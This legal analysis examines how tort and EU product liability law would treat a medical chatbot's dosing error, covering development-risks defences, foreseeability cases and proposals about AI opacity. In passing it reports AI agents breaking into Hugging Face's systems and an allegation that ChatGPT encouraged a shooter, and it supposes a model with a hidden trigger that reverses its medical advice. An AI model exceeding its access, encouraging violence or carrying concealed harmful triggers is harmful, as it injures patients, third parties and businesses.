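Suppose the chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose in October, and researchers found the cause of the dosing fault the following March. By the trial, the court knows which two drugs the chatbot confuses, and the repair looks obvious. The developer will answer that nobody could have known this in October, and that the court should judge the chatbot by what science could reveal at the time.

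Denning made the fairness argument for this position in *Roe*, when he refused to judge a 1947 accident by what was known in 1954. Nobody can guard against a danger that nobody can detect. Damages would compensate the patient, but the threat of having to pay them could not have made October's chatbot safer.

The innovation argument is mostly about insurance. In 1979, while the European Community was drafting its first product liability law, its Economic and Social Committee warned that liability for unforeseeable risks could inhibit innovation because insurance against them would probably be expensive. The European Commission replied that without such liability the consumer would have to "bear the risk of the unknown". Mr Justice Burton quotes both statements in the High Court's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an English case about infected blood. The Commission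 had a point, since someone has to bear the cost of an injury, and a developer with millions of customers can spread it more easily than one patient can. Most legal systems have compromised.

### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Lawyers call the developer's argument the state-of-the-art argument. The phrase causes confusion because people use it for three different claims:

- Industry custom: the maker did what other makers were doing.
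- The best feasible design: no safer design was practical when the maker sold the product.
- The limit of scientific knowledge: nobody could have discovered the danger.

Custom is the weakest of these. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer would therefore gain little by showing that its competitors don't check doses either.

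A maker can answer the plaintiff's claim that a reasonable alternative design existed by arguing that its own design was the best feasible one. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a model jury instruction, quotes the state's statute, under which a maker is not liable for a design if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The maker has to raise this defence itself.

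An interpretability finding can defeat a developer's claim that science could not have revealed a danger long before it defeats the claim that no better design was feasible. If researchers explain a failure in March but nobody can build a usable detector until the following year, the developer can make only the second claim in the meantime. That design argument would be weak for the dosing error, because the developer could check answers against a published table. It is stronger for fabrication in general, which Obeso and colleagues could not block without losing many correct answers.

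### Asbestos and stained teeth

New Jersey's highest court rejected the argument that makers answer only for dangers science could have revealed in a 1982 case, then largely accepted it two years later. The 1982 case, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp*, combined six suits by workers, or their survivors, over illnesses they blamed on asbestos. Some of the exposure dated to the 1930s, and the workers said the products had carried no warning before the 1960s. The makers replied that until then the medical profession had thought only textile-mill workers, who breathed far more of the dust, were in danger.

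That was open to doubt, since a Texas judge had concluded that the industry could have known by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that the makers were right about the history, but still struck out their defence. The court called state of the art "a negligence defense" because it explains why the maker was not to blame, and blame is irrelevant in strict liability. In the court's view, a company that sold an unsafe product should compensate the people it hurt.

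The court also borrowed an argument from the legal scholar Page Keeton. He noted that strict liability already covers a danger that only a genius could have discovered, which in practice the maker could not have found. He saw little reason for the maker to escape liability when the danger was just as great but even a genius would have missed it.

If courts applied *Beshada* to AI, the date of an interpretability finding would not affect a failure-to-warn claim. If a developer released a chatbot in October and researchers found a flaw in it the following March, the court would treat the developer as having known about the flaw in October. It would then ask whether releasing the chatbot without a warning was reasonable.

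In *Feldman v Lederle* (1984), Carol Ann Feldman said that Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic she took as a small child, had discoloured her teeth. Lederle, the maker, answered that the side effect was unknown when it issued its literature. Other tetracyclines had already been linked to stained teeth, but the FDA had said that only those drugs needed a warning, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs*. Doctors began complaining about Declomycin in mid-1963, and Lederle added a warning by the end of the year.

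The New Jersey Supreme Court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. It held that in other warning cases, a jury should ask whether the maker acted reasonably given what it knew or should have known, and hold it to the standard of an expert in its field. But the maker has to prove that the information was not reasonably available. Lederle had won at trial, and the court ordered a new trial.

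A federal court held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos makers in New Jersey still could not use the defence. For other products, most American states follow a rule close to *Feldman*, though they often leave the burden of proof with the plaintiff.

*Feldman* raises the question of how much a fault in one product reveals about a similar one, which will come up often with AI. Language models from different companies have much in common, and researchers outside those companies mostly study models whose internals are public. If they trace a dosing error to its cause in an open model, the developer of a closed model may say, as Lederle did, that nobody had yet linked the problem to its own product. But an expert in the field would probably have checked whether the closed model had the same problem.

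### What the new European rules cover

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will replace the 1985 product liability directive, the European Union's main source of law on this question, for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the old law covered those from before that date, so a product released on the day itself would have fallen under neither. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by changing the 9 to an 8.

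Under Article 22, member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws that achieve what the directive requires. A patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the patient would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The United Kingdom has left the EU and keeps its 1987 Act, which is based on the old directive.

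Article 4(1) of the European Union's new directive lists software as a product, which settles a question still open in San Francisco. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, state that this includes AI systems, even when people use them over the internet as a service, and that the developer counts as the manufacturer. The main exception, in Article 2(2), is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the result.

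The old rules still apply to products already on the market. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore stay under the 1985 law until the developer changes it substantially. Under recital 40, a substantial change made by a software update counts as a new release on the day it happens. Developers replace their models so often that most chatbots will probably come under the new rules fairly soon.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover pure economic loss, so Avianca could not use it to recover its legal bill. A developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person (Article 15), and a doctor's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the patient (Article 13(1)).

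A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A warning does not cure an otherwise defective product, and according to recital 31, a maker cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The warning "AI can make mistakes" would therefore protect a developer less in Europe than in the United States.

One obstacle to a claim over the dosing error is Recital 13, which excludes information from the meaning of "product" and gives the content of e-books as an example. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A developer would argue that a wrong maximum dose is the same kind of mistake. The patient could reply, as in the American argument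 about aeronautical charts, that the software malfunctioned and produced the wrong number. The patient seems to have the better argument, since the directive expressly covers software and the newspaper merely printed what a columnist wrote, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided the point for AI.

### Proof without an explanation

An American patient who has to prove a reasonable alternative design may need to know what went wrong inside the model. A European patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier:

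- If the claim is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets (Article 9). Recital 42 includes documents that the developer has to compile for the purpose.
- A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage (Article 10(2)).
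- Once the defect is established, a court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect (Article 10(3)).
- A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what they cannot prove is at least likely (Article 10(4)).

The developer can rebut all of these presumptions (Article 10(5)). A causal link can be hard to prove, for example, because proving it would require explaining "the inner workings of an AI system" (Recital 48). The patient does not even have to explain why the system's characteristics make proof difficult.

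These rules partly shift the need for interpretability from the patient to the developer. The patient can win without explaining the mechanism behind the failure, but a developer that wants to rebut a presumption may have to show what its model did in that conversation. The developer will probably also have to disclose its internal research, which might make some companies warier of doing such research.

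### The development risks defence

The presumptions do not remove the development risks defence. Under Article 11(1)(e), a maker is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time.

Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces the defence to the thalidomide disaster. The drug went on sale in Germany in 1957, and about 4,000 babies there were born with malformations after their mothers took it during pregnancy. The Commission's 1976 proposal would have made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have detected. After years of disagreement, the 1985 directive included the defence but let each country opt out of it. Finland and Luxembourg opted out completely, and Spain opted out for medicines and food.

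In 2022 the Commission proposed to end these national exceptions, but the member states wanted to keep them. Article 18 of the final text lets a country keep its existing exceptions if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country can also create new ones if they cover only specific categories of products, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. It must then normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could probably use this power to remove the defence for medical chatbots, but it would have trouble removing it for all software.

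For AI, the biggest change is the time at which the state of knowledge is assessed. Under the 1985 directive, it was assessed when the producer put the product into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) of the new directive adds the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, and under Article 4(5) a manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore keeps control for as long as the chatbot is available. If a researcher publishes a fault six months after launch and the chatbot injures a patient in the seventh month, the developer cannot rely on the state of knowledge at launch.

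The wording is less clear about a patient injured before the discovery. The article joins the two periods with "or", so a literal reading might count knowledge that emerged after the injury, as long as the developer still controlled the product. That reading would remove most of the fairness the defence is meant to provide. A court would more likely count only the knowledge available by the time of the injury.

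Another defence normally protects a maker if the defect arose after release. Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect comes from software within the maker's control, including a harmful update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under Recital 51, the directive creates no obligation to provide updates. But a developer that knows about the dosing fault and doesn't fix it will usually have to pay for the injuries, so the practical effect is much the same as a duty to update.

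### Whose knowledge counts

The standard of knowledge comes from the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's 1987 Act protected a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. Britain won, because no British court had yet read the Act in that way, but the judgment left producers with a demanding test:

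1. What counts is the state of scientific and technical knowledge, "including the most advanced level", whatever the usual practice in the industry.
2. The test is objective. The law presumes that the producer knew what science knew, so its actual ignorance is no excuse.
3. The knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

This is stricter than the standard in *Feldman*, which depends on what information was reasonably available to an expert. The court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means.

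The court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had suggested that a European producer should know about an American researcher's study in an international English-language journal. But he thought it would be unreasonable to blame the producer for missing similar work that an academic in Manchuria publishes in a local Chinese journal. He also thought that a single opinion about a hazard is enough to make the risk foreseeable, even if the rest of the profession disagrees. The judges did not expressly adopt either point, though both sides in the English blood case accepted them as the law.

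By this standard, an interpretability preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, becomes accessible almost at once because it is usually free, in English and easy to search for. The lack of peer review would matter little if a single dissenting opinion can count. Even Johnson and Huo's tipping-point papers might put developers on notice, although a developer could fairly reply that a rough forecast for small models does not enable anyone to find a fault in a commercial chatbot.

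Tesauro did allow for how far information could actually circulate, and a developer could argue that nobody can read every preprint. That argument would be weaker from a company whose own product summarises papers. Izquierdo Grau adds that machine translation has made it harder to claim ignorance of foreign research, so the Manchurian journal might no longer be a safe example of inaccessible research.

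Burton thought the best modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal was unpublished research kept inside a company's own laboratory. He did not have to decide the point, but it makes sense. If Anthropic finds a type of fault and tells nobody, OpenAI can hardly be expected to know about it.

If the research in Burton's example were the developer's own, the developer could find the dosing fault, keep it secret, and then claim that science as a whole was unaware of it. This claim is possible because an objective test, read literally, ignores what the company actually knew. A court would be very unlikely to accept it, and could say that the knowledge was plainly accessible because the company had it. The patient could also sue in negligence, which the directive still allows, and the company's actual knowledge would count heavily against it there.

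The defence also fails if someone could have discovered the defect using existing knowledge, even if nobody had looked. Tesauro expected producers to protect themselves against foreseeable risks by doing more research or taking out insurance. Existing knowledge therefore includes published methods as well as published findings, and some of those methods are very simple.

In the dosing example, which uses invented figures, about one answer in a thousand about the two drugs is wrong. A developer that asked the chatbot 3,000 realistic questions about them and compared the answers with a dosing table would have about a 95% chance of seeing the error. Doing the same for a thousand pairs of drugs with similar names would take three million questions, which a computer can ask and check by itself. The defence would probably fail in October as well as in March, because anyone could have discovered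 the fault without examining the model's internal workings.

### Infected blood

In the blood case, the High Court had to decide whether a producer can use the defence when it knows that some of its products are dangerous but cannot tell which. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products they received from March 1988 onwards. Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions sometimes caused a form of hepatitis that was neither A nor B. Britain did not begin routine screening for hepatitis C until September 1991.

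The blood authorities argued that the defence should protect them if no available test could have found the virus in the particular bag. Burton held that the defence no longer applied once accessible knowledge had revealed that the defect existed in blood generally, as it had here. From then on, a producer "continues to produce and supply at his own risk". This applied even to the blood service, which had no choice about supplying hospitals.

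Burton drew support from a German case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a crack nobody could have detected. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence, since people had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy drinks could be dangerous. The doctors in *Roe* also dealt with undetectable cracks in glass, but they did not know of the danger. An Amsterdam court, however, accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, which the donor had given too soon after infection for the tests of the time to detect the virus.

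*A v National Blood Authority* does not bind EU courts, and it interprets the 1985 wording. But the new wording is similar, and Burton's reasoning follows naturally from the idea that the defence protects makers against unknown risks.

The case matters for AI because doctors knew that transfusions could transmit this form of hepatitis before anyone had identified the virus. Under Burton's rule, knowing of the risk was enough to defeat the defence.

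### Fabrication, and failures nobody had seen

Since at least 2023, people have known that chatbots fabricate. A developer that releases one today therefore does so at its own risk, even if no one can predict which answers will be false. Knowing that a failure happens is the lowest of the four degrees of knowledge about AI failures, and it is enough to defeat the defence. Finding the mechanism later adds almost nothing to this part of the case, although it may help an American plaintiff prove that a better design was possible.

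The two sides will disagree about how broadly to describe the risk. The developer of the medical chatbot would say the defect is a previously unnoticed confusion between two particular drugs. The patient would say it is the chatbot's well-known tendency to state false medical facts with confidence. The German court described the risk in its case broadly, as the danger of reusable bottles. But if "AI makes mistakes" is a sufficient description, the defence is useless to AI developers, because every failure is a mistake. A sensible court would probably choose something in between, such as a tendency to confuse drugs with similar names, and the developer would still have trouble relying on the defence.

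A known risk can help a developer at an earlier stage of the case. Burton accepted that a product may not be defective if the public fully knows about a risk and accepts it. The blood authorities could not show this, because doctors knew about the hepatitis risk but patients did not, and what the doctors knew was "of no relevance". The developer of a general chatbot has a stronger argument, after several years of publicity about invented facts. The argument is weaker for a chatbot sold as a source of medical doses, since people who accept that a chatbot may get a date wrong have not necessarily accepted that it may give them a dangerous dose. Burton refused to consider whether the producer could have avoided the defect. Later English judges have been more willing to do so, and developers in England may therefore be able to argue that fabrication is unavoidable.

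Interpretability could make a much bigger difference to failures that nobody had seen. For example, a model might give sound advice about medicines in every test, and researchers might then discover an internal feature that reverses its advice when a conversation has covered certain unrelated subjects in a certain order. Before the discovery, nobody had complained about this or had any reason to test for it, so the developer would have a development risks defence. Once the researchers publish, the risk is known, and the developer loses the defence for any later injury, even one caused by a version it released years earlier, provided that it still controls that version.

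Izquierdo Grau would not allow the defence even before the discovery. He argues that unpredictability is an inherent and well-known feature of AI, so a manufacturer cannot call any particular surprise an unknown risk. Recital 32 gives him some support: a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". But that recital explains the rule on products that keep learning after release, and recitals cannot override the articles. Article 11(1)(e) contains no exception for AI, although legislators had AI in mind when they wrote the directive. His argument is strongest for familiar types of error, where the defence would fail anyway. If it also covered the imaginary model, the article would never apply to AI.

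### The dispute over a second directive

In 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

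In October 2026, the European Parliament argued about whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the EU's AI Act, which regulates how companies develop and sell AI, already has a full set of rules. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar view of the risks from AI agents at a summit in Dublin the week before.

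Van Sparrentak's comparison is a little out of date. From 9 December, someone physically injured by a defective AI system will have roughly the same claim as someone burned by a charger. But the new directive leaves out other kinds of harm. It compensates only natural persons, so a business cannot claim for its own losses, and it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service. Van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

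Much of the debate was prompted by an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not use the product liability directive to recover its losses, even under the new rules. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer but does not compensate victims, so a business in that position has to rely on national law and will usually have to prove fault.

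## The case that developers owe the duty whether or not the mechanism is known

Several legal scholars think a developer owes patients reasonable care even if nobody could have explained beforehand why its chatbot confuses the two drugs. Anyone who releases a medical chatbot can foresee that it might give somebody a dangerous dose, and these scholars consider that enough to create the duty. The argument over what science could reveal assumes instead that the developer needed to know the cause of the error.

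The argument relies on an established rule of negligence law. A defendant is liable only for the kind of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen, but the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. However, lawyers can describe a "kind of harm" narrowly or broadly, and the description often decides the case.

### Accidents that nobody expected

The modern English rule comes from *The Wagon Mound* (1961), in which furnace oil leaked from a ship and later caught fire. According to the judgment, published on BAILII, the trial judge found that the defendant could not have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The defendant should have foreseen that the oil would foul the nearby wharf, but this did not make it liable for the fire.

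The House of Lords decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate* two years later, in 1963. One evening in November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent and explored the hole. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and it fell in. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and flames shot 30 feet into the air. The boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

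Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason, but all five judges in the House of Lords allowed his appeal. The workers should have foreseen that a child might burn himself with a lamp, and an explosion was another way of getting burned. Lord Reid said that "a known source of danger" had behaved unpredictably. Lord Jenkins pointed out that the Scottish courts' approach would let a boy sue if he spilled burning paraffin on his clothes but not if the lamp exploded in his face.

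The Supreme Court of Mississippi had taken a similar view in *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949). William Daniels, a minor, was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room with a lit gas heater. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes how a rat with gasoline-soaked fur ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, causing an explosion that killed Daniels. His employer argued that nobody could have foreseen a burning rat. The court thought the negligence lay in having gasoline near an open flame. It called whatever brought the two together "incidental", in a passage quoted in Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*.

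The employer's witnesses also insisted that they had repeatedly told staff not to use gasoline. The court took these warnings as evidence that the employer expected staff to use it anyway. By the same reasoning, a notice that "AI can make mistakes" is evidence that the developer foresaw mistakes.

Nine months after *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal ruled against an injured worker in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), which lawyers usually cite as a 1964 case. A factory treated metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. Somebody accidentally knocked the asbestos cement cover of one bath into the liquid. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years, and nobody was alarmed. Two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come in to deliver a message.

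Imperial Chemical Industries, which had installed similar covers, then ran experiments and found the mechanism. Every time the material was heated above 500°C, it broke down and produced water, which turned to steam and threw liquid out of the bath.

Doughty's lawyer argued that the employer should have foreseen burns from a splash, and that the eruption was a variant of the same accident. Lord Pearce, who had decided in the boy's favour in *Hughes*, called this "quite unrealistic". The employer was not liable, because nobody could have foreseen the eruption before the experiments. A factory that knew about the experiments and still let a cover fall in would probably be liable. *Doughty* therefore shows how discovering a mechanism can change who is liable.

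### How broadly to describe the risk

The boy and Doughty were both burned by something that everyone knew was dangerously hot. *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, a 1965 note in the *Sydney Law Review*, concludes that after *Doughty* the kind of accident must be foreseeable as well as the kind of injury. But a judge can also describe an accident in more or less detail. Doughty should have won if the accident was "hot liquid escaping from the bath", but he had to lose if it was "a chemical reaction under the surface".

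American courts have the same problem. The note mentions a 1961 case in which a federal appeals court held that a fertiliser explosion during a ship fire in Texas was unforeseeable, although the fire was foreseeable. *Doughty* has lost some authority. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, doubted it in 2004, according to the case summary *Doughty v Turner Ltd CA 1964*.

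The development risks defence raises the same problem for the dosing error. In a negligence case, the lawyers could choose among at least four descriptions:

| Description of the risk | Foreseeable before the research? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot confuses these two drugs under certain internal conditions | No |
| The chatbot confuses drugs with similar names | Probably |
| The chatbot gives someone a dangerous dose | Yes |
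| The chatbot makes mistakes | Yes, but this is true of almost any software |

*Hughes* supports the description "gives someone a dangerous dose", since the injury is an overdose and it comes from a chatbot everyone knows is unreliable. Rane goes further and treats erratic behaviour itself as a foreseeable risk, so the particular form it takes should not matter. This is close to the last description in the table, which would make nearly every AI failure foreseeable.

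A developer could answer with a passage from *Doughty*. The trial judge had ruled for Doughty because everyone knew that some substances explode in such heat. He thought the employer had to keep out anything that could explode, even if no one knew that it could. Lord Justice Diplock said this amounted to strict liability, because the whole purpose of the furnace was to put things into it. A developer could similarly say that everyone knows some questions produce wrong answers, but a chatbot exists to answer questions. The comparison is not very close, because the factory had no reason to suspect its cover, while developers know that their chatbots give wrong answers to ordinary questions.

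Choosing a description is less arbitrary if one asks whether a sensible precaution against the known risk would also have prevented the accident. A guard at the manhole would have protected the boys whether the lamp spilled or exploded. Keeping gasoline away from the heater would have saved Daniels whatever lit it. Checking the chatbot's answers against a dosing table would catch a wrong dose whatever caused it, so the developer could have protected the patient without knowing the mechanism. *Doughty* does not fit this test well, because more care with the cover would also have prevented the eruption. Diplock answered that the employer only had to prevent a harmful splash, and the cover slid in without causing one.

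A newly found mechanism matters most when no general precaution would have worked. Suppose a model gives good advice in every test, but tells patients to stop a necessary medicine if they have earlier discussed certain unrelated subjects in a particular order. A dosing table would not catch this, and ordinary testing would probably miss it. The developer would have a good argument that the case is like *Doughty*, but would lose that argument once someone discovered the trigger.

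### Opacity as the developer's choice

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives a reason to prefer the broad description when the defendant is an AI developer. Abungu argues that a model's opacity results from "abstraction choices" by developers, whereas many scholars treat opacity as an unfortunate fact that makes it hard to blame anyone.

The term builds on work by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. Engineers often define a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. The designer of a coffee machine takes water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and treats the source of the beans as outside the problem. An AI developer likewise defines the task as producing accurate outputs and lets training find whatever internal rules achieve this. The developer chooses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language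 models, over decision trees or written rules that a person could follow, because the transformer performs better.

Abungu makes the same argument about autonomy. In reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward and lets the model find its own strategies for earning it, so the developer cannot specify what the model will do in every situation. A developer that accepts such trade-offs for the sake of performance should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

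Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs when the defendant's own conduct left them without evidence. One of Abungu's examples is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that its failure to provide a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

Abungu partly accepts the counterargument that opacity is inherent in such complex systems, but thinks developers could reduce it significantly if they gave it more weight when designing a system. Another counterargument is that AI companies spend a lot on interpretability. Abungu regards this spending as a reaction to a problem the companies created, and says interpretability still comes second to performance. Industry-wide use of the same methods does not excuse developers either, because courts can find a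 common practice careless.

### What judges ask about duty

The practical value of Abungu's argument depends on which state's law applies. American courts have disagreed about duty since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, the fireworks inside exploded, and a woman some distance away was hurt. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought the railway owed care to everyone and that foreseeability was a question for the jury under proximate cause.

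In a 2011 article that Abungu summarises, the law professor Jonathan Cardi reviewed the case law of every American jurisdiction. He found that nearly all courts considered foreseeability when deciding whether a duty existed, and many called it the most important factor. They split almost evenly over what had to be foreseeable. Some looked at the harm, some at harm to this plaintiff, some at the risk, and some referred only to foreseeability in general. Most examined the particular facts of the plaintiff's injury or risk. Others said they asked about a class of risk, but often examined the facts to see whether the injury belonged to it. Only a handful consistently asked a general question about the defendant's conduct.

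Abungu finds that little has changed since then, although Kentucky and New Mexico have removed foreseeability from the duty decision. The proposal is to keep the law where it already favours plaintiffs, to make the duty question general where it does not, and to leave the close study of facts to juries at breach and proximate cause. It would affect states differently:

| How the court decides on duty | Examples | Abungu's change |
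|---|---|---|
| It in effect presumes that the harm was foreseeable | Oregon | None |
| It presumes a duty, but policy reasons can defeat it | Iowa, Nebraska | Accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security |
| It examines the facts of each case | New York | Replace this with a general category |

The general category would cover any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. (Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what people intend or value.) The plaintiff would not have to trace the injury to a particular design choice.

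Abungu gives the example of an agent that schedules a hospital's operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated how its planning software would interact with this hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Under the proposal, the judge would ask only whether the agent had malfunctioned, or otherwise fallen within the category, and injured someone. If so, the patient's family would still have to persuade a jury that the developer had been careless.

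The proposal covers only agents that work with little or no human oversight. An agent that renewed prescriptions by itself might qualify, but the chatbot in the dosing example would not, because it only answers questions. But the argument about opacity applies equally well to a chatbot, so a patient's lawyer could still use it.

### Foreseeing the category, or paying regardless

Abungu draws on two scholars with similar views. In his 2025 article *Liability of AI Agents*, Maarten Herbosch argues that liability remains possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. He thinks AI's unpredictability calls for targeted changes to tort law, not an overhaul.

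Gabriel Weil makes a similar argument about proximate cause. He would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. This would fill a gap in Abungu's proposal, which leaves proximate cause unchanged. Abungu notes that a claim can fail at that stage because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Under Abungu's proposal alone, a developer that could no longer make this argument to the judge could still make it to the jury.

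Weil also argues for strict liability. In a 2024 draft now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, he proposes that courts treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts treat blasting with explosives this way, and the defendant pays for the damage however careful it was. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, writes that negligence may be inadequate if reasonable care with AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

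Under strict liability, a patient would not need to identify a missing precaution, so the mechanism would matter much less. But courts limit strict liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, and they would still have to decide how broadly to describe that harm.

### Objections

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits AI better than strict liability, partly because developers receive only some of the benefits of their models. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might hold back products that would do more good than harm. In a negligence case, the court can consider the wider benefits when deciding what care was reasonable.

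Ramakrishnan would still make negligence easier to prove by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or was clearly less safe than people can legitimately expect, a plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. A medical chatbot that recommends four times the maximum dose would seem to qualify. Patients would get much of the benefit of strict liability, and no one would have to explain the failure.

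Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that strict liability works best when developers know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost, because it pushes them to use that knowledge. If they do not know how, strict liability only penalizes them. Choi accepts that strict liability is still the better policy for anyone who thinks AI is not ready for public release.

Another objection to Abungu's main premise is that choosing a capable but opaque design is not careless in itself. People took aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. A transparent alternative would also often be much less useful. For example, a developer could not use a simple decision tree to build a chatbot that discusses a patient's medicines in ordinary language.

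Abungu can accept most of this, because the proposal is only that opacity should not excuse a developer from having a duty. But even if the developer has a duty, the patient must still show what it should have done differently, and arguing that it should have used a simpler model will rarely persuade a jury.

The tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the test for duty at all, since nobody can take precautions against a harm they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that courts would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause. Abungu also thinks that compensating injured people is a good reason to make duty easier to establish, and that a broader duty might encourage developers to build more transparent models.

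Another worry is that the duty would create unlimited liability. Abungu answers that it would cover only personal injury, and that developers could still show they had been careful. This is a reasonable answer about who ultimately pays, but it overlooks the burden of the lawsuit itself. If judges can no longer dismiss weak cases at the duty stage, a careful developer may have to go through years of document requests and perhaps a trial. However, Choi notes that defendants in most negligence cases do not dispute duty, so developers would only be in the same position as most other businesses.

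### OpenAI and the Florida State University shooting

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reports. The parties were still arguing over the suit in October.

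This dispute concerns a man's plans rather than a model's mechanism, but it also depends on how broadly the risk is described. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen this attack at this university, but it could much more easily have foreseen that some people who discuss violence with a chatbot will go on to commit it. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that duty depends on whether the defendant created a general zone of risk, and that the particular facts should be considered under proximate cause. If the federal judge follows *McCain*, OpenAI's ignorance of the plan will probably help it more on proximate cause than on duty.

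OpenAI can also rely on the general rule that nobody has to prevent another person's crime. Choi mentions an exception for defendants who actively increased the danger. That exception may apply if the plaintiff can prove her allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman.

### When the developer blames the AI

Choi argues that a developer is still responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. He is therefore unpersuaded by the defense that the AI's own decision broke the causal link between the company's conduct and the injury. This defense is stronger if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

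California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under the statute, defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. In the dosing case, the developer could not argue in a California court that the chatbot had acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen this confusion between two drugs. The court would still have to choose between the narrow description of the failure and the broad one.

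### What knowing the mechanism still changes

If a court accepts the broad description, an interpretability finding has little bearing on whether the developer owes a duty. It can still help the patient prove breach and causation, and it may affect the size of the award.

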